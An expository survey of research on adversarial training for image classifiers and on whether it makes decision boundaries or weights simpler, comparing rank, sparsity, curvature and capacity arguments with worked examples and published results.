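# Adversarial training and the simplicity of decision boundaries

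## Adversarial training, decision boundaries and what "simple" can mean

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. Even when a neural network classifies photographs well, an attacker can often change its answer by shifting every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. At each step of adversarial training, the trainer creates these examples by perturbing the training inputs, within a set size, to raise the network's error as much as possible, and then fits the network to them using their original labels.

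Adversarial training makes a network more robust, but researchers disagree about whether it also leads to a simpler or more complex solution than ordinary training. They also disagree about whether simplicity is what lets a network do well on inputs it wasn't trained on.

Some researchers hold that adversarial training makes networks simpler. Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, concluded from small image networks that it leads to low-rank and sparse weights. Newer work partly supports this view on other measures. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that adversarial training moves the boundary between classes away from the inputs and flattens it. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that language models with low-rank weights lose less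 accuracy under attack, but this is evidence for the converse claim that low rank helps robustness, not that robust training lowers rank.

The opposite view is older. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, who gave adversarial training its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), argued there that a robust boundary can be "significantly more complicated" than one that merely separates the clean data. In a 2018 exchange reprinted in the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly guessed that the smallest network that classifies all perturbed images correctly is bigger than the smallest one that gets most of them right. Experiments in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) give this view some support, since robustness to most attacks tended to rise with the complexity of the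 model.

A third position is that rank plays "little to no role" in either robustness or generalisation. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) concluded this in *Truth or Backpropaganda?* after raising and lowering the rank of image networks.

Some of this conflict arises because "simple" is used in different senses. Langenberg and colleagues looked at matrices of weights, Paiton and colleagues at the shape of a surface in the space of images, and Christiano at the size of network a task requires. None of these quantities determines the others. But Langenberg and Goldblum used the same formula for rank and still disagreed, so agreeing on definitions would not resolve all of the conflict.

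### Classifiers, boundaries and margins

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, say the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network returns the class with the highest score. The letter θ stands for all the weights.

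The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the network's answer changes from one class to another. Paiton and colleagues define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of points where the two scores are equal, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x), though the answer changes only at those points where no third class scores higher. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so the boundary for such images is a surface of 3,071 dimensions, and any picture of it on a page is a slice or a projection.

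The margin of an input is its distance to the decision boundary, which depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The Euclidean or ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change every pixel by a small amount. For example, a linear classifier might give an input with two coordinates the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ and use the sign of the score to decide the class. An input that scores 10 then has a Euclidean margin of 10/√(3² + 4²) = 2 and an ℓ∞ margin of 10/(3 + 4), about 1.43. Multiplying both weights by 100 raises the score to 1,000 but changes neither distance, so a gap between scores, which some authors also call a margin, can't be used in place of the distance.

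Deep networks have no such formula, so Paiton and colleagues search for the nearest boundary point with a numerical optimiser. The distance they find is an upper bound, because the search may have missed a closer point.

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack. An input withstands every allowed attack if the network classifies it correctly and its margin, in the attacker's norm, exceeds the perturbation radius ε, the largest change that the attacker may make. In 2019, Goldblum and colleagues measured both accuracies for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, clean accuracy was 94.66%, but robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 of the brightness scale was 0.00%. After adversarial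 training, clean accuracy was 79.37% and robust accuracy was 35.38%. At the much smaller radius of 1/255, robust accuracy was 31.98% after ordinary training and 74.27% after adversarial training, so a robust accuracy means very little without its radius. The 2026 measurements by Paiton and colleagues are consistent with these results, since the training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

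### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's scores get worse for the correct label y. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker chooses the perturbation δ, and the inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on the input x. The outer minimum means that the trainer minimizes the average of this loss over the data. If the trainer could bring that average close to zero, no attack within the radius would work on that data, whatever method the attacker used.

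Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the perturbation radius of the clean image. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the weights fixed. The sign of each entry indicates whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss. The attacker uses only this sign, moving every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The projection then returns any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. For example, suppose ε = 0.3 and a pixel that started at 0.50 is now at 0.795. A step of 0.01 would take it to 0.805, and the projection would return it to 0.80.

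For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. After the last step, the trainer updates the weights as usual, using the perturbed images as training data. Danskin's theorem implies that this update reduces the worst-case loss when the loss is smooth and the attacker has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues concede that neither condition holds for their networks, but they cite the steady fall in loss on perturbed images during training as evidence that the procedure still works.

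To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of test images. The final losses were tightly bunched, without outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close, but not proof. Since a stronger attack can only lower robust accuracy, any measured value is an upper bound. The accuracy of their MNIST network fell from 95.6% against an attack that takes one full-sized step to 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and to 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

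The choice of attack also matters for training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step attack at a large radius, the networks overfitted to the attack's narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness against PGD. Although such networks are adversarially trained, we may learn little about robust solutions from their weights or boundaries.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, applies the same scheme to a language model, GPT-2 Small. Text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed slightly as pixels can, so the attack perturbs the vectors that represent the tokens, using ten PGD steps and a Euclidean radius of 5 to 10% of the vectors' average length. The training loss is a weighted mix of the clean and attacked losses, whereas Mądry and colleagues train on the attacked loss alone.

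### Singular values, rank and effective rank

Much of the dispute concerns the rank of weight matrices. Every matrix rotates its input (possibly with a reflection), stretches it along perpendicular axes, then rotates it again. The stretch factors are the singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which equals the number of independent directions in the output.

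Rank is a poor measure for trained networks because it counts every nonzero singular value equally, whether it is 0.000001 or 100, and noisy training rarely produces singular values of exactly zero. Researchers therefore use an effective rank, which varies continuously. The term has two definitions.

Langenberg and colleagues divide the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares):

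effective rank = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The measure equals 1 when the matrix has one non-zero singular value. For a matrix of rank k, which has k non-zero singular values, it is at most √k by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it reaches √k only when all k values are equal. A value of 5 may therefore belong to a matrix with 25 equally strong directions. Goldblum and colleagues used the same formula to test Langenberg's claims.

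The other definition dates from 2007 and comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, first turn the singular values into shares that add up to one, pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), and then take the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

effective rank = exp( −Σ pₖ log pₖ )

Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread. It is zero when one share makes up the whole total and log k when k shares are equal, so this effective rank lies between 1 and the true rank. Roy and Vetterli illustrate it with a cloud of points in two dimensions whose coordinates are highly correlated. The cloud's matrix has rank 2, but nearly all the spread runs along one line, so the effective rank is only slightly above 1. Under both definitions, multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant leaves the effective rank unchanged.

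The two can rank the same pair of matrices in opposite orders:

| Singular values | Rank | Nuclear over Frobenius | Exponential of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.40 | 1.98 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.28 | 2.21 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The matrix in the top row has a nuclear norm of 7 and a Frobenius norm of 5, so their ratio is 1.40. The shares of its singular values are 3/7 and 4/7, which have an entropy of 0.683, and the exponential of that is 1.98. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 has norms of 13 and √103 (about 10.15), so the ratio is 1.28. Its shares are 10/13 and three times 1/13, with an entropy of 0.794 and an exponential of 2.21. The second matrix, which has one dominant direction, is therefore simpler than the first by the norm ratio but more complex by the entropy.

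The formulas disagree because they treat small values differently. The three ones contribute only 3 of the 103 in the sum of squares, but they supply about three quarters of the entropy. Putting both measures on the same scale doesn't remove the disagreement. Squaring the norm ratio gives a number between 1 and the rank, as the entropy version does, but the two matrices then score 1.96 and 1.64, which is still the opposite of their order under entropy. If a training method strengthened one direction of a matrix while leaving a long tail of weak ones, two researchers using different formulas could correctly report that effective rank fell and that it rose.

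"Robustness", like "rank", can mean different things. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *The Grokked Illusion*, use the entropy definition of effective rank and link a higher rank to greater robustness, by which they mean that a network keeps an old skill while it memorises new data. They don't test adversarial inputs, so the finding doesn't bear directly on adversarial training.

### Other things that "simple" can mean

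Low rank is one sense of simplicity. The literature uses at least five more:

- Sparse weights: most entries of the weight matrices are zero or close to it.
- Few features: the network represents and uses few distinct patterns in its inputs.
- Low curvature: the decision boundary is nearly flat in the neighbourhood of the data.
- Few boundary pieces: the boundary consists of few separate sheets or flat facets.
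- Short description: a small network, or a short program, can reproduce the classifier.

A network can be simple in one of these senses and complex in another. For example, an identity matrix is sparse but has full rank, while a square matrix filled with ones is fully dense but has rank 1. The same is true of decision boundaries. Suppose a classifier looks only at the average brightness of an image and switches its answer back and forth fifty times as the brightness rises. It uses one feature and needs only a rank-1 first layer, but its boundary consists of fifty flat, parallel sheets. A classifier that separates the inside of a sphere from the outside has a boundary that is a single piece and can be described in one line, but that curves in every direction and depends on every pixel.

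Trained networks show such splits as well. Elimadi compared an adversarially trained GPT-2 Small with an ordinarily trained copy on a task where the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to. The robust copy had 1,196 features active on the task, and the ordinary copy had 1,612. Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind the behaviour, a set of internal connections that reproduces it when the rest of the network is disrupted. To recover 70% of the behaviour, the robust copy needed 1,000 connections and the ordinary copy 512. At 85%, the lowest level Elimadi counts as a circuit, both needed 1,000. At 90%, the robust copy still needed 1,000, but the ordinary copy needed 4,000. The copy with fewer active features therefore had the smaller circuit only when the circuit had to match the original behaviour closely.

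## The case that adversarial training simplifies

The argument that adversarial training simplifies a classifier is strongest for linear classifiers, where a short derivation gives the attack's exact effect on the weights. Parts of the argument also apply to deep networks, where adversarial training makes the network's output change less around each image. The argument that it also produces low-rank weights is much weaker, because a penalty can reduce a matrix's norm while raising its effective rank.

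### The attack as a penalty on the weights

A linear classifier with weights w gives the input x the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Let the label y be +1 or −1, so that the classifier is right when the signed score y(w·x) is positive. An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the signed score by y(w·δ). Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker can choose each coordinate of δ separately. The most damaging choice for coordinate i is to move it by the full ε in the direction that lowers the signed score, which takes away ε|wᵢ|. Adding up the coordinates gives

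lowest signed score = y(w·x) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, is the ℓ1 norm of w. An attacker with a Euclidean radius of ε does best by moving straight against the weight vector, which lowers the signed score by ε‖w‖₂. In general the reduction is ε times the dual norm of w, the largest value of w·δ that any δ of length one can reach when the attacker's norm measures the length. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms are dual to each other, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

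With this formula, the trainer no longer has to search for the worst perturbation. If the loss is the logistic loss, adversarial training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁))

An ℓ1 penalty favours sparse weights because it pulls each weight toward zero with the same force, however small the weight is. A weight that improves the fit too little therefore goes to zero. A squared ℓ2 penalty pulls less as the weight shrinks, so it tends to leave many small nonzero weights.

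Ordinary weight decay also penalises the size of the weights, but it adds the penalty outside the loss, giving loss + λ‖w‖₁. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) compared the two methods in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. Under a Euclidean attack, the signed score equals ‖w‖₂ times (the signed distance to the boundary − ε), so adversarial training treats every input as if it lay ε closer to the boundary. Weight decay instead keeps ‖w‖₂ small, so inputs on the correct side of the boundary still contribute to the loss.

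Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggested in 2015 that a penalty inside the loss could disappear once the classifier made confident predictions. Galloway and colleagues object that this can happen only when ε is small, and it did not happen in their experiments. The gradient helps explain why the penalty can persist. For one example, the gradient is the slope of the loss multiplied by (−yx + ε sign(w)). As the classifier grows confident, the slope falls towards zero, which shrinks the data term and the penalty term by the same factor. Under ordinary weight decay, only the data term shrinks, and the weights stop growing when the penalty matches it. The penalty inside the loss can therefore keep shaping the direction of w without limiting its length.

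The 2018 experiments used a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. After adversarial training with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, clean accuracy was about 96% and robust accuracy at the same radius was about 71%. A classifier with ℓ2 weight decay had the same clean accuracy but only 41% robust accuracy. However, adversarial training had concentrated the weight on a few pixels. An attacker who could change a small number of pixels without limit could reduce the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to chance, while an undefended classifier withstood the same attack. When Galloway and colleagues raised the radius to 0.5, training failed. No classifier could have succeeded at that radius, because an attacker who can change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

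### Strong and weak features

A small example shows why an ℓ∞ attack removes features. Suppose each input has one strong feature equal to y and a hundred weak features equal to 0.1y. If all 101 weights are 1, the signed score is 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 101, so an attack with ε = 0.2 lowers the score by 20.2, to −9.2, and the classifier misclassifies every input.

A weight of size a on a weak feature adds 0.1a to the signed score but lets the attacker subtract 0.2a, so the best weight for each weak feature is zero. The same weight on the strong feature adds a and lets the attacker subtract 0.2a, for a net gain of 0.8a. A classifier that puts a weight of 11 on the strong feature and zero on the others has a signed score of 11 on clean inputs and 8.8 under attack.

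In this example, a feature is worth using only if its size exceeds ε. All 101 features qualify when ε is below 0.1, and only the strong one does when ε is between 0.1 and 1. When ε is above 1, using any feature hurts more than it helps, so the best weights are all zero. The resulting classifier is as simple as possible but useless, because it gives every input the same score.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a noisy version of this problem. The strong feature agrees with the label in, say, 95% of cases. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is of the order of 1/√d. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging all d cancels most of the noise, and the average predicts the label correctly more than 99% of the time when η is at least 3/√d. An ℓ∞ attack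 with ε = 2η can shift every mean from ηy to −ηy, so the average then predicts the wrong label just as reliably.

For η of at least 4/√d, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a linear classifier gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, which makes both accuracies 95%. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, so a more elaborate classifier would not avoid the trade-off. The simpler solution therefore has a clean accuracy about four points lower, a loss that does not appear in the noiseless example.

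They found a similar pattern in a linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, but adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation was below a threshold that depended on ε. They also trained a classifier in the ordinary way on only the few pixels that correlated best with the label, and it was more robust than the adversarially trained one. For this task at least, dropping weak features seems to be enough to produce robustness.

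In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to deep networks. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker perturbs each input to make y·f as low as possible. Useful features that fail the second test are non-robust. An ordinary loss function rewards both kinds, but the adversarial loss penalises reliance on the non-robust ones.

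To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. For each CIFAR-10 image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded much as it did to the original. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and it had good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy on the original test set. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network as the source, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Ordinary training on the filtered data was therefore enough to produce substantial robustness, although the filtering used an adversarially trained network.

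In a second experiment, they perturbed each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, and relabelled it with that class. Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. When the new class was random, ordinary training on these images gave 63.3% accuracy on the unaltered CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 95.3% for the original training set and 10% for guessing. Accuracy was still 43.7% when the new class depended on the old one, so that relying on robust features would consistently give the wrong answer. This is strong evidence that ordinary networks use real patterns that people can't see and that adversarial training could remove.

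Adversarial examples need not all come from such a pattern. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a construction by Preetum Nakkiran that exploits no non-robust feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as ordinary image features, since a network should then be able to learn good representations from them alone. These objections matter because adversarial training simplifies a network when it removes a feature, but repairing a blind spot could just as well add detail to the boundary.

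The type of attack matters too. Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a Euclidean attack on two classes that form normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the data spread in each direction. The ordinary classifier weights each direction by the inverse of its variance, so it relies heavily on directions in which the data hardly vary. Adversarial training at a small enough radius learns the same means, but replaces Σ with

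½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as ε rises. If λ is 10, for example, a variance of 0.01 becomes about 0.137, and the inverse falls from 100 to 7.3. A variance of 1 becomes 1.19, and the inverse falls only from 1 to 0.84. The classifier relies much less on the fragile direction, but no weight has to reach zero. A Euclidean attack thus evens out the classifier's sensitivity where an ℓ∞ attack can delete features.

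### What gradient descent converges to

Many weight vectors can make the training loss nearly zero, so the outcome also depends on which one gradient descent finds. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, answered this question for linear classifiers on data that a flat boundary can separate without error. The weight vector grows without limit, because making it longer always lowers the loss, but its direction settles. Ordinary gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest Euclidean margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the closest training input.

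Adversarial training with a Euclidean attack approaches the same direction if ε is smaller than that largest margin. The ordinary solution is already as robust to Euclidean attacks as a linear classifier can be, so adversarial training does not simplify it. Adversarial training does converge faster. With ε just below the margin, the error in direction after T steps shrinks roughly as 1/√T, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training.

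An ℓ∞ attack changes the limit to the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin on the perturbed data. Li and colleagues show that this classifier minimises ‖w‖₂ + k‖w‖₁ among those that give every clean training input a signed score of at least 1. It is a compromise between a Euclidean and a sparse solution, and the constant k depends on ε. If ε is too large for any linear classifier to withstand the attack on all the training data, the loss instead has a single finite minimum, and adversarial training gives the same weights as ordinary training with a suitable ℓ1 penalty added to the loss.

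For the example with one strong and a hundred weak features, the limit is easy to calculate. The weight on each feature is proportional to its size minus ε, or zero if the difference is negative:

| Training radius ε | Strong weight | Each weak weight | ℓ∞ margin | Euclidean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

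The top row shows ordinary training. This classifier relies less on the weak features than the one with equal weights did, but its ℓ∞ margin is below 0.2, so an attack with ε = 0.2 still succeeds. Sparse weights raise the ℓ∞ margin more than fivefold but lower the Euclidean margin by almost a third. This fits what Galloway and colleagues found with digits, where the sparse classifier did better against small changes to every pixel and worse against large changes to a few pixels.

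The ℓ∞ result of Li and colleagues requires very small training steps. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove convergence to the same direction for any constant step size. They assume that the data stay separable under attack, that each step uses the whole training set, and that the attacker finds the exact worst perturbation. After t steps, the distance to the limiting direction is at most of the order of ln ln t / ln t, and they give a dataset of two points on which it shrinks no faster. This ratio falls extremely slowly, from about 0.19 after a million steps to 0.12 after a trillion, so real training may stop well short of the sparse solution.

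Feng and Paudice also prove that no step size guarantees a low loss within a fixed number of steps. Their proof uses a dataset much like the example above, with a single input that has one coordinate of size 2 and many coordinates smaller than ε. The limiting classifier ignores the small coordinates, but during training their weights keep jumping back and forth across zero. Each weight is tiny, but together they let the attacker keep the loss high. For any number of steps T, there is a dataset of this kind for which the loss after T steps still exceeds a positive constant that depends only on ε. The construction needs about 16T⁴ small coordinates, so the result is weak evidence about images, but it shows that the classifier may not be simple when training stops, even if the optimum is.

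### Deep networks near the data

Near any given image, a deep network behaves almost like a linear function, although it has no single weight vector. The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each class score changes with each pixel, so a small perturbation δ changes the scores by about Jδ. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For these networks, the approximation is exact as long as δ doesn't switch any unit on or off.

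Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, used this approximation to extend the linear argument to deep networks. The largest Euclidean change that a perturbation of length ε can cause in the scores is ε times the largest singular value of J. A PGD attack can find this perturbation because each step multiplies δ by J and then by its transpose, as the power method does to compute the largest singular value. Training against the attack is therefore equivalent to adding a penalty on the largest singular value of J at each training image. For attacks measured in other norms, the penalty is on the corresponding operator norm of J, which is the size of the largest output J can produce from an input of length one. For a linear classifier with one score, J is w, and the operator norms for Euclidean and ℓ∞ attacks are the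 ‖w‖₂ and ‖w‖₁ of the linear case.

The equivalence holds for an attack that maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed scores, whereas the standard method of Mądry and colleagues maximises the classification loss. It also depends on the linear approximation, which gets worse as ε grows. Still, Roth and colleagues found the predicted effects in large networks in 2019. Adversarial perturbations lined up with the leading singular vectors of J, and adversarial training lowered the singular values and made the networks much more linear around the data.

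This penalty applies only near the training images. Roth and colleagues describe an ideal robust classifier as one whose scores are almost constant within each class and change abruptly in the empty space between classes. Its Jacobian would be small at every image and very large in between. Other methods penalise the largest singular value of each weight matrix, because the product of these values limits the network's sensitivity everywhere. Adversarial training imposes no such limit, so a network can be smooth around its data without having small weight matrices.

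In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much the loss curves as the pixels change. They took a ResNet-18 that had finished ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. At 100 random test images, the loss curved much less after the extra training. The decision boundary also looked flatter in cross-section. Measurements by Paiton and colleagues (2026) are consistent with these results.

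With the flatter loss, a stronger attack hardly did better than a weak one. Before the extra training, accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 was 38.0% against a one-step attack and 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD. Afterwards it was 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is almost linear, the gradient at the clean image already points in nearly the best direction for the attack, so further steps add little.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the length of the smallest successful perturbation, assuming that a quadratic function describes the loss near the image. Let g be the length of the gradient, c the amount by which the loss must rise before the answer changes, and ν the largest curvature. The bound is

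(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With g = c = 1, the bound rises from 0.2 at a curvature of 40 to 0.5 at a curvature of 4, and approaches 1 as the curvature goes to zero. The bound is exact when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. The average cosine between these two directions rose from 0.43 to 0.90 after the extra training.

To find out whether low curvature causes the robustness or merely accompanies it, they trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. The table gives their 2018 results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

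| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The curvature penalty achieved 83% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. I think this is the best evidence that smoothness accounts for much, but not all, of the robustness that deep networks gain from adversarial training.

 

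However, this is the curvature of the loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant changes that curvature without moving the decision boundary.

Feng and Paudice measured a different kind of flatness, the curvature of the loss as the weights change. In their 2026 experiments on CIFAR-10, they trained four types of network with full-batch gradient descent. In ordinary training, this curvature usually rose and then hovered around 2 divided by the step size. In adversarial training, it rose and then drifted downwards. Random perturbations of the inputs didn't have this effect, so the decline seems to depend on the attack. However, a flat loss in the space of weights isn't one of the senses of simplicity at issue here, and it doesn't imply a flat boundary in the space of images.

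Allen-Zhu and Li's *Feature Purification* (2020) proposes that ordinary training gives a hidden unit the weights for a useful pattern plus small traces of many others. The traces have little effect on a clean image, but an attacker can change the image along all of them at once, much as with the hundred weak features. Adversarial training removes the traces. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer networks on a simplified model of data. Each unit becomes simpler in this account, but the network may still represent just as many patterns as before.

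### Why smaller norms need not mean lower rank

A penalty on the largest singular value tends to raise a matrix's effective rank, so the operator-norm result does not readily explain the low-rank weights that Langenberg and colleagues reported after adversarial training. Take the matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 from the earlier comparison of rank measures. The penalty lowers the 10 and leaves the ones unchanged. If the 10 falls to 5, the nuclear norm is 8 and the Frobenius norm is √28, so the effective rank by that ratio rises from 1.28 to 1.51. By the entropy definition, it rises from 2.21 to 2.93. If the largest value falls to 1, both measures reach the maximum for a matrix of rank 4.

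The normal-distribution example of Ilyas and colleagues behaves the same way. The inverse variances were 100 and 1 after ordinary training, and 7.3 and 0.84 after adversarial training. If we treat each pair as the singular values of a matrix, the nuclear-over-Frobenius effective rank rises from 1.01 to 1.11. The adversarially trained classifier is less sensitive in both directions, but its sensitivity is spread more evenly between them.

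Adversarial training may also lower the other singular values, as Roth and colleagues observed for the Jacobian. But effective rank falls only if the weaker directions shrink proportionally more than the strong ones, and the operator-norm argument doesn't imply that they do. The Jacobian also differs from the weight matrices. For ten classes it has ten rows, so its rank is at most 10 even if every hidden layer has full rank.

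Sparsity alone doesn't guarantee low rank either, because zeros scattered across a matrix need not limit its rank. Zeros that fill whole columns do. In the example with 101 features, a first layer that ignores all the weak features has a single non-zero column, so its rank is 1. This is probably the best argument that robustness leads to low rank, but it requires every unit in the layer to ignore the same inputs.

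A penalty on the nuclear norm lowers rank because it acts on singular values as an ℓ1 penalty acts on individual weights. For example, suppose we look for the matrix that minimises its nuclear norm plus half its squared Frobenius distance to the original matrix. To get the solution, we subtract 1 from each of the original's singular values, stopping at zero, so 10, 1, 1, 1 become 9, 0, 0, 0.

Ordinary weight decay can amount to this penalty. Suppose that two successive layers have weight matrices A and B with no non-linear function between them, so that together they multiply the input by W = AB. For single numbers with ab = w, the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/2 is |w|. For matrices, the smallest possible value of half the sum of all squared entries in A and B is the nuclear norm of W, provided that the layer between them is wide enough. Weight decay penalises this sum, so it favours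 a low-rank W even without adversarial training. With a non-linear function between the layers, the identity no longer holds exactly, though a similar tendency may remain. If a robust network has low-rank weights, the cause could therefore be weight decay rather than adversarial training, and to tell which, one must compare it with an ordinarily trained network under the same weight decay.

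## The case that robustness needs a more complex boundary

Adversarial training makes a classifier simpler when the features that survive the attack are simple, as in the example with one strong and a hundred weak features. But the robust features may be complicated. A network then needs a more complex boundary to withstand the attack, and a network too small to represent that boundary will fail.

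Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane that a straight line separates. An ℓ∞ attacker can move each point anywhere within a small square around it. The line cuts through some of these squares, and only a winding boundary keeps every square on the correct side.

### Network size and adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues tested this idea in 2017 by varying the size of their networks. On MNIST, they started with two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a further layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled all three. Small networks classified the digits accurately after ordinary training, but after PGD training with ε = 0.3 they assigned every image to the same class. At 16 times the starting width, PGD training produced a network that kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack.

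On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times wider. The attacks had an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and the last column gives the loss on the examples used for training:

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | PGD attack | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
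| One-step | Narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| One-step | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| PGD | Narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

The wide network's loss on the attacked training images was about fifty times lower. Its test accuracy was 7.9 points higher on clean images but only 2.1 points higher on attacked ones. Greater capacity therefore helped much more with fitting the attacked training images than with withstanding attacks on new images.

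Other experiments from the period found that making a network wider does not always help. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) trained networks with a method that guarantees a limit on the error under any allowed attack. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the robust error fell from 6.51% to 4.79% as the network became eight times wider, but rose to 5.27% at sixteen times the width because of overfitting. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) found that robust regularisation, which is meant to keep a network's output stable under attack, worked less well in wider models.

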